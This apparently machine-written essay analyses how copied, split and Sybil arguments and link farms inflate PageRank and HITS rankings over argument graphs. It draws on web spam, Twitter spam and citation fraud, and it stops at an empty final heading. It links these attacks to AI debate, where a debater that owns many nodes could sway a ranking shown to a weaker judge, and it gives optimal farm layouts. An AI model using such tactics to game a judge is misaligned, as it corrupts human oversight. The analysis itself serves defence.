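# Duplicated and Sybil Arguments in Authority Rankings over Argument Graphs

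## Background: how an authority ranking scores arguments

An authority ranking orders the nodes of a network by a score computed from the links between them. A link from a high-scoring node counts for more than a link from a low-scoring one. As Franceschet's review *PageRank* recounts, Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin ranked scientific journals in 1976 by the rule that a journal is influential if other influential journals cite it. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page applied the same circular rule to web pages. They called the method PageRank and built the Google search engine on it. Researchers now use it on networks of genes, roads and sports teams, among others.

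Some researchers have also applied authority ranking to arguments. An argument graph is a network whose nodes are arguments or claims and whose edges show that one supports, attacks or cites another. An authority ranking uses only the edges, so nobody has to read the arguments to score them. This is why the method is attractive for large collections and why it matters who can easily add nodes and edges.

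### An argument graph and its edges

Suppose a house fire has two rival explanations. Claim H is that the fire began in the kitchen, and claim R is that it began in the garage. Three arguments support H: an investigator found the deepest charring beside the stove, a neighbour saw smoke at the kitchen window first, and the alarm log shows that the kitchen detector went off before any other. The only argument for R is that firefighters found a petrol can in the garage. The graph has six nodes, one for each claim and argument, and four arrows, each running from an argument to the claim it supports. No arrow points to an argument or leaves a claim.

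All four arrows are support edges, each running from a reason to the claim it supports. If someone objects that the petrol can was empty and had stood in the garage for years, that objection is a reason against an argument, so its edge is an attack. If an insurer's letter mentions the investigator's report, the edge is a citation, which is much less informative because the insurer may have relied on the report, disputed it, or listed it for completeness. A program can usually collect citations from links and reference lists, but a person or model has to interpret the text to tell support from attack.

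The best-known formal model of argumentation, by Phan Minh Dung, has only attack edges, and later "bipolar" frameworks add support edges. PageRank has one kind of edge and treats it as an endorsement. *PageRank as an Argumentation Semantics* (Albini, Baroni and colleagues, 2020) interpreted PageRank as a rule for the strength of arguments. Attacks had no effect under this rule, so an argument with ten attackers scored the same as one with none. Other rules, called gradual semantics, do subtract for attacks, and copying affects their scores differently.

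### The PageRank equation

PageRank scores a node by the share of time a random walker spends there. At each step the walker restarts with probability 0.15, the reset probability, and otherwise follows one of the current node's outgoing links, chosen uniformly at random. The reset vector gives the probability that a restart lands on each node. In standard PageRank, this is 1/N for each of the N nodes.

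One detail needs a decision. A node without outgoing links, such as H or R, leaves the walker with nowhere to go. The usual remedy is to let the walker jump from there to a node drawn from the reset vector, just as in a restart. The full equation for the score s(v) of a node v is then:

s(v) = 0.15 · r(v) + 0.85 · [ Σ s(u)/d(u) + D · r(v) ]

The sum runs over all nodes u that link to v, and d(u) is the number of outgoing links from u. D is the total score of all nodes without outgoing links, and r(v) is the reset probability of v, here 1/N. The scores add up to 1.

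Each score depends on others, but *PageRank beyond the Web* (Gleich, 2014) shows that the equation always has exactly one solution. To find it, a program starts with the reset vector and repeatedly substitutes the latest result into the right-hand side. Each round reduces the remaining error to at most 0.85 times its previous value. According to Franceschet, getting three correct digits takes 43 rounds.

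In this equation, a node's influence grows with its own score, which is the "authority" in authority ranking, and the node divides that influence among its outgoing links. Albini and colleagues find this division odd in an argument graph, because an argument that supports ten claims passes only a tenth as much to each as an equally strong argument that supports one. It is hard to see why supporting nine other claims should make an argument a weaker reason for the tenth.

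### The running example

In the fire graph, N is 6. Nothing links to the four supporting arguments, so they all have the same score, c, which comes entirely from the walker restarting or jumping away from H and R. H receives the same c, plus 0.85 of the score of each of its supporters, since each supporter has only one outgoing link. A claim with m such supporters therefore scores c(1 + 0.85m), so H scores 3.55c with three supporters and R scores 1.85c with one.

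The four supporters score c each, H scores 3.55c and R scores 1.85c. These scores add up to 9.4c, which must equal 1, so c is about 0.106, H scores 0.378 and R scores 0.197. Gleich proves that, in general, one can solve for the raw scores without treating dead ends (nodes with no outgoing links) specially, then divide by the total. The result is exactly the PageRank in which a walker at a dead end jumps to a node drawn from the reset vector.

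Some implementations treat dead ends differently, which changes the scores. The survey *Efficient Algorithms for Personalized PageRank Computation* (2024) lists three common treatments: a dummy node that absorbs the walker, links from each dead end to every node (the choice made here), and a link from each dead end to itself. With self-links, the same fire graph gives H 0.592, R 0.308 and each supporter 0.025. Scores from implementations that treat dead ends differently are therefore not comparable, though in this graph the ratio of H to R is 1.92 both with self-links and with links to every node.

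If the alarm log also supported a third claim, it would pass only half its weight to H, and H's score would fall from 3.55c to 3.125c even though the evidence for a kitchen fire had not changed.

### PageRank applied to real arguments

Wachsmuth, Stein and Ajjour (2017) made the best-known attempt to rank arguments this way in *"PageRank" for Argument Relevance*, to help search engines return the most relevant arguments on a controversial topic. They split each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and add an edge between two arguments when the conclusion of one is a premise of the other. A conclusion scores highly when many arguments use it as a premise, and higher still when the conclusions of those arguments also score highly. An argument with several premises divides its credit equally among them.

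Credit therefore flows in the opposite direction from the fire example, where a supporter passes weight up to the claim it supports. In the scheme of Wachsmuth and colleagues, a conclusion passes weight down to the premises it rests on, much as a paper passes weight to the works it cites. H would gain nothing from the charring, the smoke and the alarm log, but it would gain if someone argued "the fire began in the kitchen, so the landlord's faulty stove is to blame". Anyone who compares results for two argument rankings should check this direction first, because it determines whether a manipulator would want to add new supporters or new arguments that build on the claim.

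The full model also changes the reset vector, so that the walker restarts more often at arguments on web pages with a high PageRank. An argument on a well-linked news site therefore gets a higher baseline score than the same argument on an unknown blog. Wachsmuth and colleagues had no page scores for their data, so they used a uniform reset vector in the experiment.

Their data came from the Argument Web, a database of hand-annotated arguments. They merged units (premises or conclusions) only when the text matched exactly, which left 31,080 distinct units, of which 28,795 took part in 17,877 arguments. From this graph they selected conclusions that two experts agreed were real claims of general interest, and ended with 32 conclusions and 110 arguments for or against them. Seven experts in computational linguistics and information retrieval then ranked the arguments for each conclusion by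 how much each contributed to accepting or rejecting it.

The comparison used Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two orderings that is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The experts did not agree much with one another, with a mean τ of 0.36 over pairs of experts. PageRank reached 0.28 against the experts' rankings. Without ties, a τ of 0.28 means that two rankings order 64% of pairs the same way, and 0.36 means 68%. The baselines did worse, with 0.10 for counting how often an argument's premises occur in the graph and 0.19 for counting how many premises it has.

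The 0.28, however, comes from the best of four ways to combine premises' scores into an argument's score. Only the sum worked well; the average gave 0.02 and the minimum 0.01. A sum favors arguments with more premises, regardless of their links. In *Structure or Content?*, Feger, Steimann and Meter (2020) rebuilt the graph and varied the weight on links, and agreement with the experts was highest when that weight was zero. At zero, every unit has the same score, so the summed score is just a count of premises. This does not fully match the original paper, where the premise count reached only 0.19, but the reproduction leaves little reason to credit the link structure for the result. A method that compared the wording of premises and conclusion using word vectors reached 0.47. On the only benchmark of its kind here, the case for ranking arguments by their links is therefore weak even when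 nobody manipulates the ranking.

Wachsmuth and colleagues justify the approach by observing that authors choose their own premises but cannot control who reuses their conclusions. This holds when each author writes a few arguments and the others are strangers, but not when one party writes many of the arguments. They note that link farms, groups of web pages set up to link to one another, distort PageRank and that some such tricks will carry over to argument graphs. They suggest leaving out edges between arguments on the same page, but otherwise set defences aside for simplicity.

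### AI debate

AI debate is one setting in which a single party can write many arguments. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides which wins. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Evidence so far is mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI judges mostly gained nothing comparable and sometimes did worse. In the original proposal, each debate follows a single line of argument, so there is little to rank. An authority ranking applies when a system collects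 many arguments from both sides into a graph and scores them for the judge. The owner of a node is the party that wrote or controls it, so each debater then owns many nodes.

### Exact copies, paraphrases and Sybil arguments

A copy is an argument that repeats another's content and adds no evidence. An exact copy repeats it word for word, and a program can find it by comparing text. A paraphrase makes the same point in other words. For example, "the worst burning was next to the cooker" adds nothing to the investigator's report of charring by the stove. To find a paraphrase, a program must judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The exact-match rule of Wachsmuth and colleagues would treat these two sentences as separate units. They chose that rule to avoid false matches, and in 2017 they described recognizing paraphrases as unsolved in general.

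Copying need not be dishonest. Twenty newspapers that print one agency report have produced twenty copies without any wish to mislead.

A Sybil argument is one that someone presents as coming from an independent source although the same party controls others in the graph. The term comes from computer security. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, considered computer networks that protect themselves by redundancy, for instance by asking several machines the same question. This protection fails if one machine can pose as many. Douceur showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. In the fire example, a garage owner who wants the kitchen blamed might post as three neighbours, each with a different account of the smoke. Because the accounts need not resemble one another, comparing their wording may reveal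 nothing, and detecting the deception would then depend on information about who wrote them.

Hidden ownership and copying can occur together, as when one party rewords a single argument five times and signs each version with a new name. They can also occur separately. If one of the three "neighbours" attaches a genuine photograph with a reliable time stamp, the photograph is evidence regardless of who posted it. Hidden ownership does the most damage when an argument depends on trusting its source.

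### Why repetition is not evidence

The odds form of Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how much more likely each new piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a source's report is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the report doubles the odds. Five such sources, if independent, raise even odds to 2⁵ = 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. Independence means that once the truth of the claim is fixed, what one source reports has no bearing on what another reports.

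If the other four reports are instead copies of the first, then given that the first report exists, they would appear whether the claim is true or false. Each copy therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the odds stay at 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

Many real cases fall between full copying and full independence. Suppose a source reports in favour of a claim with probability 2/3 if the claim is true and 1/3 if it is false. A second source repeats the first half the time and otherwise reports independently with the same probabilities. After a favourable first report, the second is favourable with probability 5/6 if the claim is true and 2/3 if it is false. A favourable second report therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.25, whereas an independent one would double them.

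PageRank does not account for any of this. In c(1 + 0.85m), m is the number of supporting nodes, regardless of their origin. Suppose the fire must have begun in either the kitchen or the garage, the two are equally likely initially, and each independent supporter doubles the odds of its claim. The odds then favor H over R by 4 to 1. If the three arguments for H all repeat a single source, the two claims are equally likely. PageRank gives H 0.378 and R 0.197 in both cases.

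## How copied arguments raise a PageRank score

In the fire graph, claim R (the fire began in the garage) ranks below claim H (it began in the kitchen) because R has one supporter and H has three. Suppose the owner of R posts four reworded copies of the petrol-can argument, each with a single link to R. The copies contain no new evidence, so the odds still favour H by 4 to 1, but PageRank now ranks R first.

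A claim with m supporters that link to nothing else scores c(1 + 0.85m), where c is the score of a node without incoming links. R now has five supporters and scores 5.25c, while H stays at 3.55c. The eight supporters score c each, which brings the total to 16.8c. Since all scores must sum to 1, c is about 0.060, R about 0.313 and H about 0.211.

| Change to the fire graph | Score of R | Score of H |
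|---|---|---|
| None | 0.197 | 0.378 |
| Two copies of R's supporter | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| Three copies | 0.294 | 0.237 |
| Four copies | 0.313 | 0.211 |
| Four copies, and R links back to its five supporters | 0.406 | 0.076 |

Two copies produce a tie, and three reverse the order. The order also reverses if dead ends link to themselves instead of to every node, where four copies give R a score of 0.525 and H a score of 0.355.

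R overtakes H because the walker restarts at each copy as often as at any other node. It then moves from the copy to R with probability 0.85, so each copy adds 0.85c to R's score, whatever the copy's text.

The copies also dilute the other nodes' scores. Restarts are now spread over ten nodes instead of six, and c drops from 0.106 to 0.060. If the four new nodes had been about another subject and had no links, H would still have fallen from 0.378 to 0.265, and R from 0.197 to 0.138. Dilution lowers all the old scores in the same proportion, so by itself it cannot change their order, but it does matter if a system compares scores with a fixed cut-off. A judge who sees only claims above 0.3 would no longer see H after someone added four irrelevant nodes.

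Splitting an argument works as well as repeating it. The petrol-can argument contains at least three statements: the can held petrol, it stood in the garage, and firefighters found it. If an owner enters these as three separate supporters of R, R ties with H at 3.55c. An honest annotator who divides arguments finely would have the same effect by accident. *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar construction on general graphs, replacing one link from u to v with many two-step paths. This can raise v's PageRank score almost without limit, although a walker who never restarts would spend nearly the same share of time at v as before.

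### The closed farm

The last row of the table shows a stronger attack that was already known from web spam. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) call it a spam farm in *Link Spam Alliances*. In its simplest form, k copies link to a target, the target links back to all k of them, and no other links enter or leave the group.

Take a graph of N nodes in total, with no dead ends. Let T be the target's score and b the score of each copy. Each copy sends everything it passes on to the target, and the target divides what it passes on among k copies, so

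T = 0.15/N + 0.85 · k · b

b = 0.15/N + 0.85 · T/k

Putting the second equation into the first gives

T = 0.15/N + 0.85k · 0.15/N + 0.7225 · T

so that 0.2775 · T = 0.15(1 + 0.85k)/N. Since 0.2775 is 0.15 × 1.85, the result is

T = (1 + 0.85k) / (1.85N)

With 100 copies, one target and 1,000 other nodes, N is 1,101 and T is 0.042. The average score is 1/N, so the target scores about 46 times the average with no endorsements from anyone else. That ratio, 86/1.85, does not depend on N. In a graph of any size, a target with 217 copies would outrank a rival that honestly earned 100 times the average score.

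The farm holds (k + 1)/N of the total score, or 9.2% in this example. No link leads in or out, so the walker is inside the farm only if its latest restart landed there, which happens with probability (k + 1)/N. An owner's share of the total score therefore equals the owner's share of the nodes. The links within the farm determine how that score is divided, and here the target gets a little under half and the copies share the rest.

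Raising the reset probability helps little. If the walker restarts half the time instead of 15%, the same farm still gives its target 34 times the average score. An attacker can gain score just by adding nodes, because every new node receives restarts. Farach-Colton and colleagues prove that no ranking that treats all nodes alike can resist copying, which is why some defences allow restarts only at trusted nodes.

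### How returning links trap the walker

A node's PageRank score is the share of time the walker spends there, so it equals 1 divided by the average number of steps between visits. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, use this to separate what a node's own links do from what everyone else's links do. Their theorem amounts to

s(v) = 0.15 · p / (1 − q)

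Here p is the probability that a walker that has just restarted reaches v before the next restart, and q is the probability that a walker that has just left v returns before the next restart. The outgoing links of v affect q but not p, because the walker has not yet used them when it first reaches v.

Copies raise p. In the farm above, a restart lands on the target with probability 1/N and on a copy with probability 100/N, and a walker on a copy goes on to the target 85% of the time, so p is 86/N. Links from the target back to the copies raise q. Without them, if the target linked to some distant part of the graph, q would be close to zero and the target would score 0.15 × 86/N, or 12.9 times the average. With them, the walker goes from the target to a copy and back unless it restarts on one of the two steps, so q is 0.85² = 0.7225. Each arrival at the target then leads to an average of 1/0.2775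 = 3.6 visits, which raises the target's score to 46.5 times the average.

This part of the attack needs only one extra node. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman analysed how much a page can gain from Sybils in *Manipulability of PageRank under Sybil Strategies* (2006). Hopcroft and Sheldon cite that work for the finding that, at typical reset probabilities, a page can often multiply its score by 3 to 4 by forming a two-node loop with one partner and dropping its other links. The formula gives a ceiling of 3.6 for a page that already has many incoming links. A page that nobody links to gains more in relative terms, because restarts that land on its partner also add to its score, which rises from 0.15/N to 1/N, nearly seven times as much. Cheng and Friedman's definition of PageRank differs significantly from the standard one, but Du, Shi and Zhao note in *Using Spam Farm to Boost PageRank* (2007)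 that the same proof ideas easily adapt the result to the standard definition.

A returning link looks normal on the web, but in an argument graph made of support edges it is circular reasoning. R is a reason to believe there was a petrol can in the garage, and the petrol can is a reason to believe R. A program can find such loops, and whoever builds the graph can delete them, which removes the factor of 3.6. The rule has to cover longer loops too, since a three-step loop still multiplies the target's score by 2.6. It also has to cover self-links, which have a larger effect, since a farm target whose only link goes to itself scores 86 times the average. However, deleting loops does not change the copies' restarts, and the first four rows of the fire table do not depend on loops.

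### The best arrangement of links

Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail (2018) prove in *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs* that when attackers control their own outgoing links but not the target's, the target's score is highest if every attacker links only to the target. With a fixed number of copies, linking them to one another to make each look important therefore gives the target a lower score. The paper also works out four arrangements exactly for a target with no outgoing links, and these formulas apply directly to R. The table gives R's score in units of c, so the middle column can be compared with H's 3.55.

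| Arrangement of R's supporters | 5 supporters | 100 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Each links only to R | 5.25 | 86.0 |
| All link to R, and all but one also link to that one | 5.00 | 79.7 |
| All link to R and form a ring | 4.70 | 74.9 |
| All link to R and to each other | 3.66 | 6.4 |

Links between copies lower R's score because a walker that moves from one copy to another may restart before it reaches R. The more links the copies have to one another, the longer the walker wanders among them. If all the copies link to each other, R's score can never exceed 6.67c, no matter how many copies there are.

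Adalı and colleagues also prove that the same arrangement gives the target the best position in the ranking. This does not follow from the result about scores, because an attack could raise the target's score while raising another node's score above it. In their experiments on random graphs, some coordinated patterns did almost as well as the best one, which gives an attacker some freedom to vary the pattern.

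The most effective attack uses nodes with no visible connection to one another, and honest agreement can have the same structure. In the fire graph, H has three separate pieces of evidence and R has one argument and two copies, but their links form the same pattern. Telling the two cases apart requires the content of the arguments or information about who wrote them.

An attacker can hide further by not linking directly to the target. Adalı and colleagues show that, if every path to the target must have at least a given length, one of the best options is for every attacker to link to the same intermediate node. In the fire graph, the owner of R could post four arguments for believing that the petrol can was there. The petrol-can argument would score 4.4c and R would score 4.74c, still well ahead of H. The extra step reduces what the new nodes pass on to R by 15%.

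Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina find that a manipulator who also controls the target should have it link only to its copies. A link to one copy traps the walker as well as links to all of them, and is easier to miss. By their formula, a link from outside the farm, such as one the spammer places on an open message board, is worth about 6.7 copies if the linking page has an average score and no other links, since a copy without incoming links has only 0.15 of the average score.

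Their proof wrongly assumed that the score flowing in from outside was fixed, and concluded that all outside links should go straight to the target. Du and colleagues corrected the error. In a counterexample with a six-page graph, an outside page that already links to the target adds a link to one of the copies, and the target's score rises from 0.4223 to 0.4245. The new link sends the copy some of the walkers who would have left for unrelated pages, and the copy passes them on to the target. The corrected result is that outside pages should link to the target and to every copy, under mild conditions on the graph and on the pages they already link to, while the advice for copies stays the same.

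Two farms can raise their targets' scores further by cooperating. If each has 100 copies and the targets link to each other instead of back to their copies, the formula of Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina gives each target 86 times the average score, up from 46.5. The combined score of the two farms stays the same, but less of it sits on the copies. A party that owns two claims which plausibly support each other can do this alone. If the farms instead share their copies, so that each copy links to both targets, both targets get the average of the scores they had as separate farms, which helps only the smaller farm.

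*On the α-Sensitivity of Nash Equilibria in PageRank-Based Network Reputation Games*, by Chen, Teng and colleagues, treats each node as a player that picks outgoing links to maximise its own score. A node's best choice is to link only to the nodes most likely to lead the walker back to it. So in any connected network where no player can gain by changing its links, every link is mutual. If every node in an argument graph chose its links this way, a link would show that two nodes benefit from each other, but not whether one is a good reason for the other.

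### When copying fails or backfires

Copying a supporter raises a claim's score, but copying the claim itself usually lowers it. Suppose H appears in two versions, "the fire began in the kitchen" and "the kitchen is where it started", and all three supporters link to both. Each supporter divides its weight between them, so each version scores c(1 + 0.85 × 1.5) = 2.275c instead of 3.55c. With three versions, each scores 1.85c, the same as R. If there are two versions and two supporters link only to the first while the third links only to the second, the versions score 2.7c and 1.85c.

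A manipulator could use this to harm a rival. The owner of R cannot redirect the links from H's supporters if their authors set them. But if a program reads the texts and adds the edges, a paraphrase of H may draw links away from the original. H loses out only if the versions are ranked separately. Together they score 4.55c, more than H had alone, because the second version adds its own restarts. A system that scores each version and then adds the scores would therefore reward copying the claim.

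Adding an outgoing link to an argument also reduces the score it passes to each claim it already supports. If each of the five petrol-can arguments also supported a third claim, R would fall from 5.25c to 3.125c, below H. Copies therefore raise a claim's score most when they support only that claim. This pattern is unusual enough in real discussions that it may be a weak warning sign. Repeating a link from an argument with no other links gains nothing, because the argument already passes all its score to the one claim it supports.

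A copy does not inherit the original's score either, so copying a famous argument gains no more PageRank than copying an obscure one. Suppose ten other reports back up the investigator's finding about the charring, which then scores 9.5c. A copy of the finding scores only c, because the ten reports still link to the original. If some of them switch to the copy, the original loses what the copy gains, but H's score does not fall, because both versions pass their weight on to it.

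### HITS: hubs and authorities

HITS (Hyperlink-Induced Topic Search), which Jon Kleinberg introduced in 1999, is the other well-known link ranking from the early web. It gives each node two scores. A node's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the nodes that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the nodes it links to (Gayo-Avello, 2010, *Nepotistic Relationships in Twitter and their Impact on Rank Prestige Algorithms*). A program repeats the two sums until the scores settle, rescaling them each time to keep them from growing without limit. Unlike PageRank, HITS has no restarts and does not divide a node's weight among its links. In an argument graph, claims with many good supporters would be authorities, and arguments that support many good claims would be hubs.

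Copying affects HITS scores more strongly than PageRank scores. If every node in the fire graph starts at 1, H has authority 3 and R has authority 1 after one round. H's supporters then get hub score 3 and R's supporter gets 1, so in the next round H has authority 9 and R has 1. The ratio triples every round, and in the limit H has all the authority. With the four copies added, H has 3 and R has 5 after one round, then 9 and 25, and in the limit R has all the authority. Under PageRank, the same four copies left H with two thirds of R's score.

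Hub scores in HITS are easy to fake because they depend only on a node's own outgoing links, which its author chooses. Suppose someone wants to promote a new claim Z, that the landlord must pay for the damage. An argument that supports only Z gives it no authority in the limit. One argument that supports both Z and H gives Z 30% of H's authority, putting Z ahead of R, and becomes the best hub in the graph, above H's three honest supporters. With three such arguments, Z reaches 62% of H's authority. The link to H gives the argument its hub score under HITS, whereas under PageRank it would halve what the argument passes to Z.

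Farach-Colton and colleagues describe the same two steps for web pages. A spammer creates pages that link to well-known authorities, which makes the new pages strong hubs. These hubs can then turn any page into an authority, again for free. Kleinberg designed HITS to run on a small graph of pages relevant to one query, and Gayo-Avello notes that well-connected pages on another topic can pull the results away from the query. A graph of the arguments on one disputed question is about as small, so a few new nodes can be enough to determine which claim ranks first.

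## Manipulated rankings on the web and in citation data

Search engine optimisers, who work to raise websites in search results, built the first link farms in 1999 to target Inktomi, an engine that supplied results to several popular search sites. Inktomi relied on counts of incoming links, and every month it dropped pages with few links from its main index. Sites that all linked to one another stayed in the index. When Google became popular, the operators adapted their farms to PageRank.

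PageRank's inventors did not expect manipulation to work. Gayo-Avello quotes their original paper as calling the method "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests". That passage was about versions in which the walker restarts at chosen pages, but its reasoning applies to PageRank generally: to score highly, a page needs links from either one important page or many unimportant ones, and its owner must convince others to add them. This assumes that other people own the unimportant pages, but an owner who can create a thousand pages can add the links without convincing anyone.

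HITS fared worse. Farach-Colton and colleagues write that its weakness was well understood by 2004, and they cite Asano and colleagues as reporting that spam had made it unusable by 2007.

Some members of the early farms collected incoming links and then hid their own outgoing ones, so managers had to police them. A farm with a single owner avoids this problem. Many private blog networks, which exist to promote their owners' other sites, are farms of this kind. Search engines filtered out pages with typical farm features and sometimes removed whole domains, and in September 2014 Google manually penalised private blog networks. Links between an owner's blogs help Google find the rest of the network, so owners have a reason to leave them out. Adalı and colleagues proved that copies raise the target's score most when they link only to the target, so leaving out the other links does not weaken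 the manipulation.

### Mutual following on Twitter

Gayo-Avello measured who gains under different rankings of Twitter users. He collected 27.9 million English tweets from January to August 2009 and built a graph of 1.8 million users, with a link from each user to every account they followed. Spammers want an audience for their advertising links. Many users follow back anyone who follows them, so spammers follow thousands of strangers and often unfollow those who do not follow back. The average spammer in the data had 3,203 followers, compared with 82 for the average user.

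The study compared verified accounts, spammers and aggressive marketers. The verified accounts, mostly celebrities, companies and media, represented the users who ought to rank highly. A detector identified the spammers from their links, keywords and user names, and about 87% of the accounts it flagged were actually spammers. The marketers had profiles that resembled those of spammers. The table shows each group's share of the total score.

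| | Verified accounts | Spammers | Marketers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all users | 0.3% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| PageRank | 12.7% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| HITS authority | 1.65% | 5.2% | 11% |
| TunkRank | 21.5% | 0.74% | 1.9% |
| PageRank, discounting mutual follows | 10.9% | 0.22% | 1.05% |

Spammers and marketers together made up 1.5% of users but held 4.7% of PageRank and 16.2% of HITS authority, about ten times the authority of the verified accounts. By the study's averages, spammers received about a tenth of all follow links but only 1.4% of PageRank. This is probably because PageRank divides each account's weight among the accounts it follows, and accounts that follow everyone back follow thousands of others. HITS does not divide the weight. TunkRank, which Daniel Tunkelang proposed for Twitter, also divides each follower's attention, and it passes on almost none of the follower's own influence.

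For the last row, Gayo-Avello weighted the score each user passes on by the user's ratio of followers to accounts followed. For users with no more followers than accounts followed, the ratio left out mutual links. This cut the spammers' share by 84%, the marketers' by 68% and the verified accounts' by 14%, but it also left many users with a score of almost zero. When Gayo-Avello instead used the same idea to prune the graph and then ran ordinary PageRank, spammers and marketers held 6.1%, more than before.

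These spammers wanted readers and may never have thought about PageRank. Their high scores could have been a by-product of seeking readers, so a ranking can be distorted without anyone attacking it.

### Planted papers in Google Scholar

In science, the usual score is a plain count. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, shows each researcher's total citations and h-index, the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Neither is an authority ranking, because a citation from an unknown paper counts as much as one from a famous paper. Experiments on Google Scholar therefore show how easily someone can add nodes and links, but not how PageRank would score them.

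Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013), in *The Google Scholar Experiment*, used the crudest method they could think of to inflate their group's citation counts. They copied text from the group's website, put it through Google Translate and split it into six documents by an invented author, Marco Alberto Pantani-Contador. Each document cited the same 129 papers by members of the group. In April 2012 they put the documents on a university web page, and 25 days later Google Scholar had indexed them. The three researchers' citation counts rose from 862 to 1,297, from 227 to 416 and from 4 to 29. Their h-indices rose less, from 15 to 17, from 9 to 11 and from 1 to 4. One journal that often published the group would have climbed from 20th to 5th among Spanish-language journals if Google had updated its journal ranking then.

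Google removed the documents two days after the researchers announced the experiment. The record of an earlier test document, which the announcement did not mention, stayed in the system for weeks longer. Google apparently reacted to the publicity and did not detect the fakes itself.

Language models have since made the documents easier to write. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write 20 articles about fake news and listed an invented researcher at an invented university as an author. The articles cited only each other and some papers that did not exist. ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers, posted them instantly, and the preprint servers Authorea and OSF accepted them after two days. The researchers could not open an account at arXiv, which requires an institutional email address or an endorsement from another scientist.

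Google Scholar credited the invented researcher with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and listed the profile as the 36th most cited in its field. It also indexed the papers that did not exist. Google never intervened. Authorea deleted the articles after two weeks, but the citations from them stayed on the profile.

Twenty papers that all cite one another produce 380 citations. If they had no other links in or out, and every paper in the graph cited at least one other, PageRank would give each of the twenty the average score. Their citation counts, by contrast, increase with every link inside the group.

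In *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025) describe uploading a ChatGPT-written paper to ResearchGate. It cited at least three papers that they already suspected of being fake, and the citation counts of those papers rose within 24 hours. Notices on the title page and at the end stated that AI had generated the paper as an experiment, but the count uses only the links, so the notices had no effect. The paper was still online when Al-Sinani and Mitchell wrote up the result. This was one upload to one site, but it shows how few barriers there are to inflating citation counts.

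### Bought citations and citation cartels

Ibrahim and colleagues also bought citations from a "citations booster" service after tracing many low-quality papers to its ResearchGate account. For a small fee, the service delivered 50 citations to their invented researcher within weeks. The citations came from five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a chemistry journal, although they discussed the politics of fake news. In two of the five papers, the main text mentioned none of the works in the reference list. The same papers also cited other authors in bulk, so the seller was probably filling several orders at once.

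Citation buyers have a clear motive. Ibrahim and colleagues sent a survey to more than 30,000 staff at ten top universities, and most of the 574 who replied consider citation counts when they evaluate candidates. Of those who do, over 60% take the counts from Google Scholar. The respondents may not be typical, because so few people replied.

To find scientists who buy citations, the researchers propose the c²-index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite a scientist at least n times. In a random sample of 900 Google Scholar profiles, the highest value was 25, and very few exceeded 10. Five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45. Pioneers can also score highly if other papers often cite several of their works together, so a second version multiplies the index by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those n papers. No Nobel laureate scored above 2 on this version,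 while four scientists involved in public scandals all scored above 5.

*Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) began when one of the researchers found a nonsensical paper online under their own name. The search led to five ResearchGate accounts with invented owners, which had uploaded 2,988 papers. Roughly 1,000 of these seemed intended to boost citations. The researchers found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. These groups supplied 22 of one author's 27 citations and 224 of another's 436. High-energy physics papers also formed such groups, but most were small, and many arose only because that dataset leaves out references to papers outside it. The study began with suspect accounts, so it cannot show how common the practice is. The researchers could not establish who runs the accounts.

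A citation cartel is a group of authors or journals that cite one another to raise their scores. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a cartel is defined by its pattern of links, so a program can search the graph for it. The graph cannot show for certain that a citation was bought, because it does not record payments. Cartels are still hard to prove, since collaborators also cite one another for good reasons. Erdoğan and colleagues describe a detection method that removes random citations from a network, tries to reconstruct them and flags those it cannot reliably recover. It may also flag honest citations that happen to be unusual.

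Paper mills, companies that sell fabricated research papers, combine fake nodes with cartel-like links. A team led by the statistician Adrian Barnett ran a text classifier over 33,159 articles from 20 molecular cancer journals and flagged 4,085 as possible mill products. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that the flagged papers received 50 to 100% more citations than the others within one to three years but had fewer readers. They mostly cited and were cited by other flagged papers. 许's Chinese news report on the same study, *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (2026), adds that 57% of the citations to two of the journals came from flagged papers. For one of these journals, the flagged papers may have raised the two-year citation rate by 10 to 21% each year.

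The classifier flags some genuine papers. Barnett replies that the sample is large enough for the overall trend to hold despite these errors. False alarms concentrated in one sub-field could still explain part of the clustering, since papers in a sub-field cite each other anyway. But they would not easily explain high citations with low readership.

The publisher of the two journals was still reviewing the findings in July 2026. Elsewhere, publishers have acted on a large scale, though late. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* estimates that there are more than 400,000 suspected mill papers from the past 20 years. Wiley has retracted nearly 11,000 of them and closed 19 journals.

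References to works that do not exist are also becoming more common. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) describes an audit of 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing. The share with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 1,600 in 2023 to 1 in 435 in early 2026, and publishers had retracted only two of the 619 affected papers. Most of these references are probably language-model errors that benefit nobody, but an index that counts them adds nonexistent works to its citation graph.

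### What carries over to argument graphs

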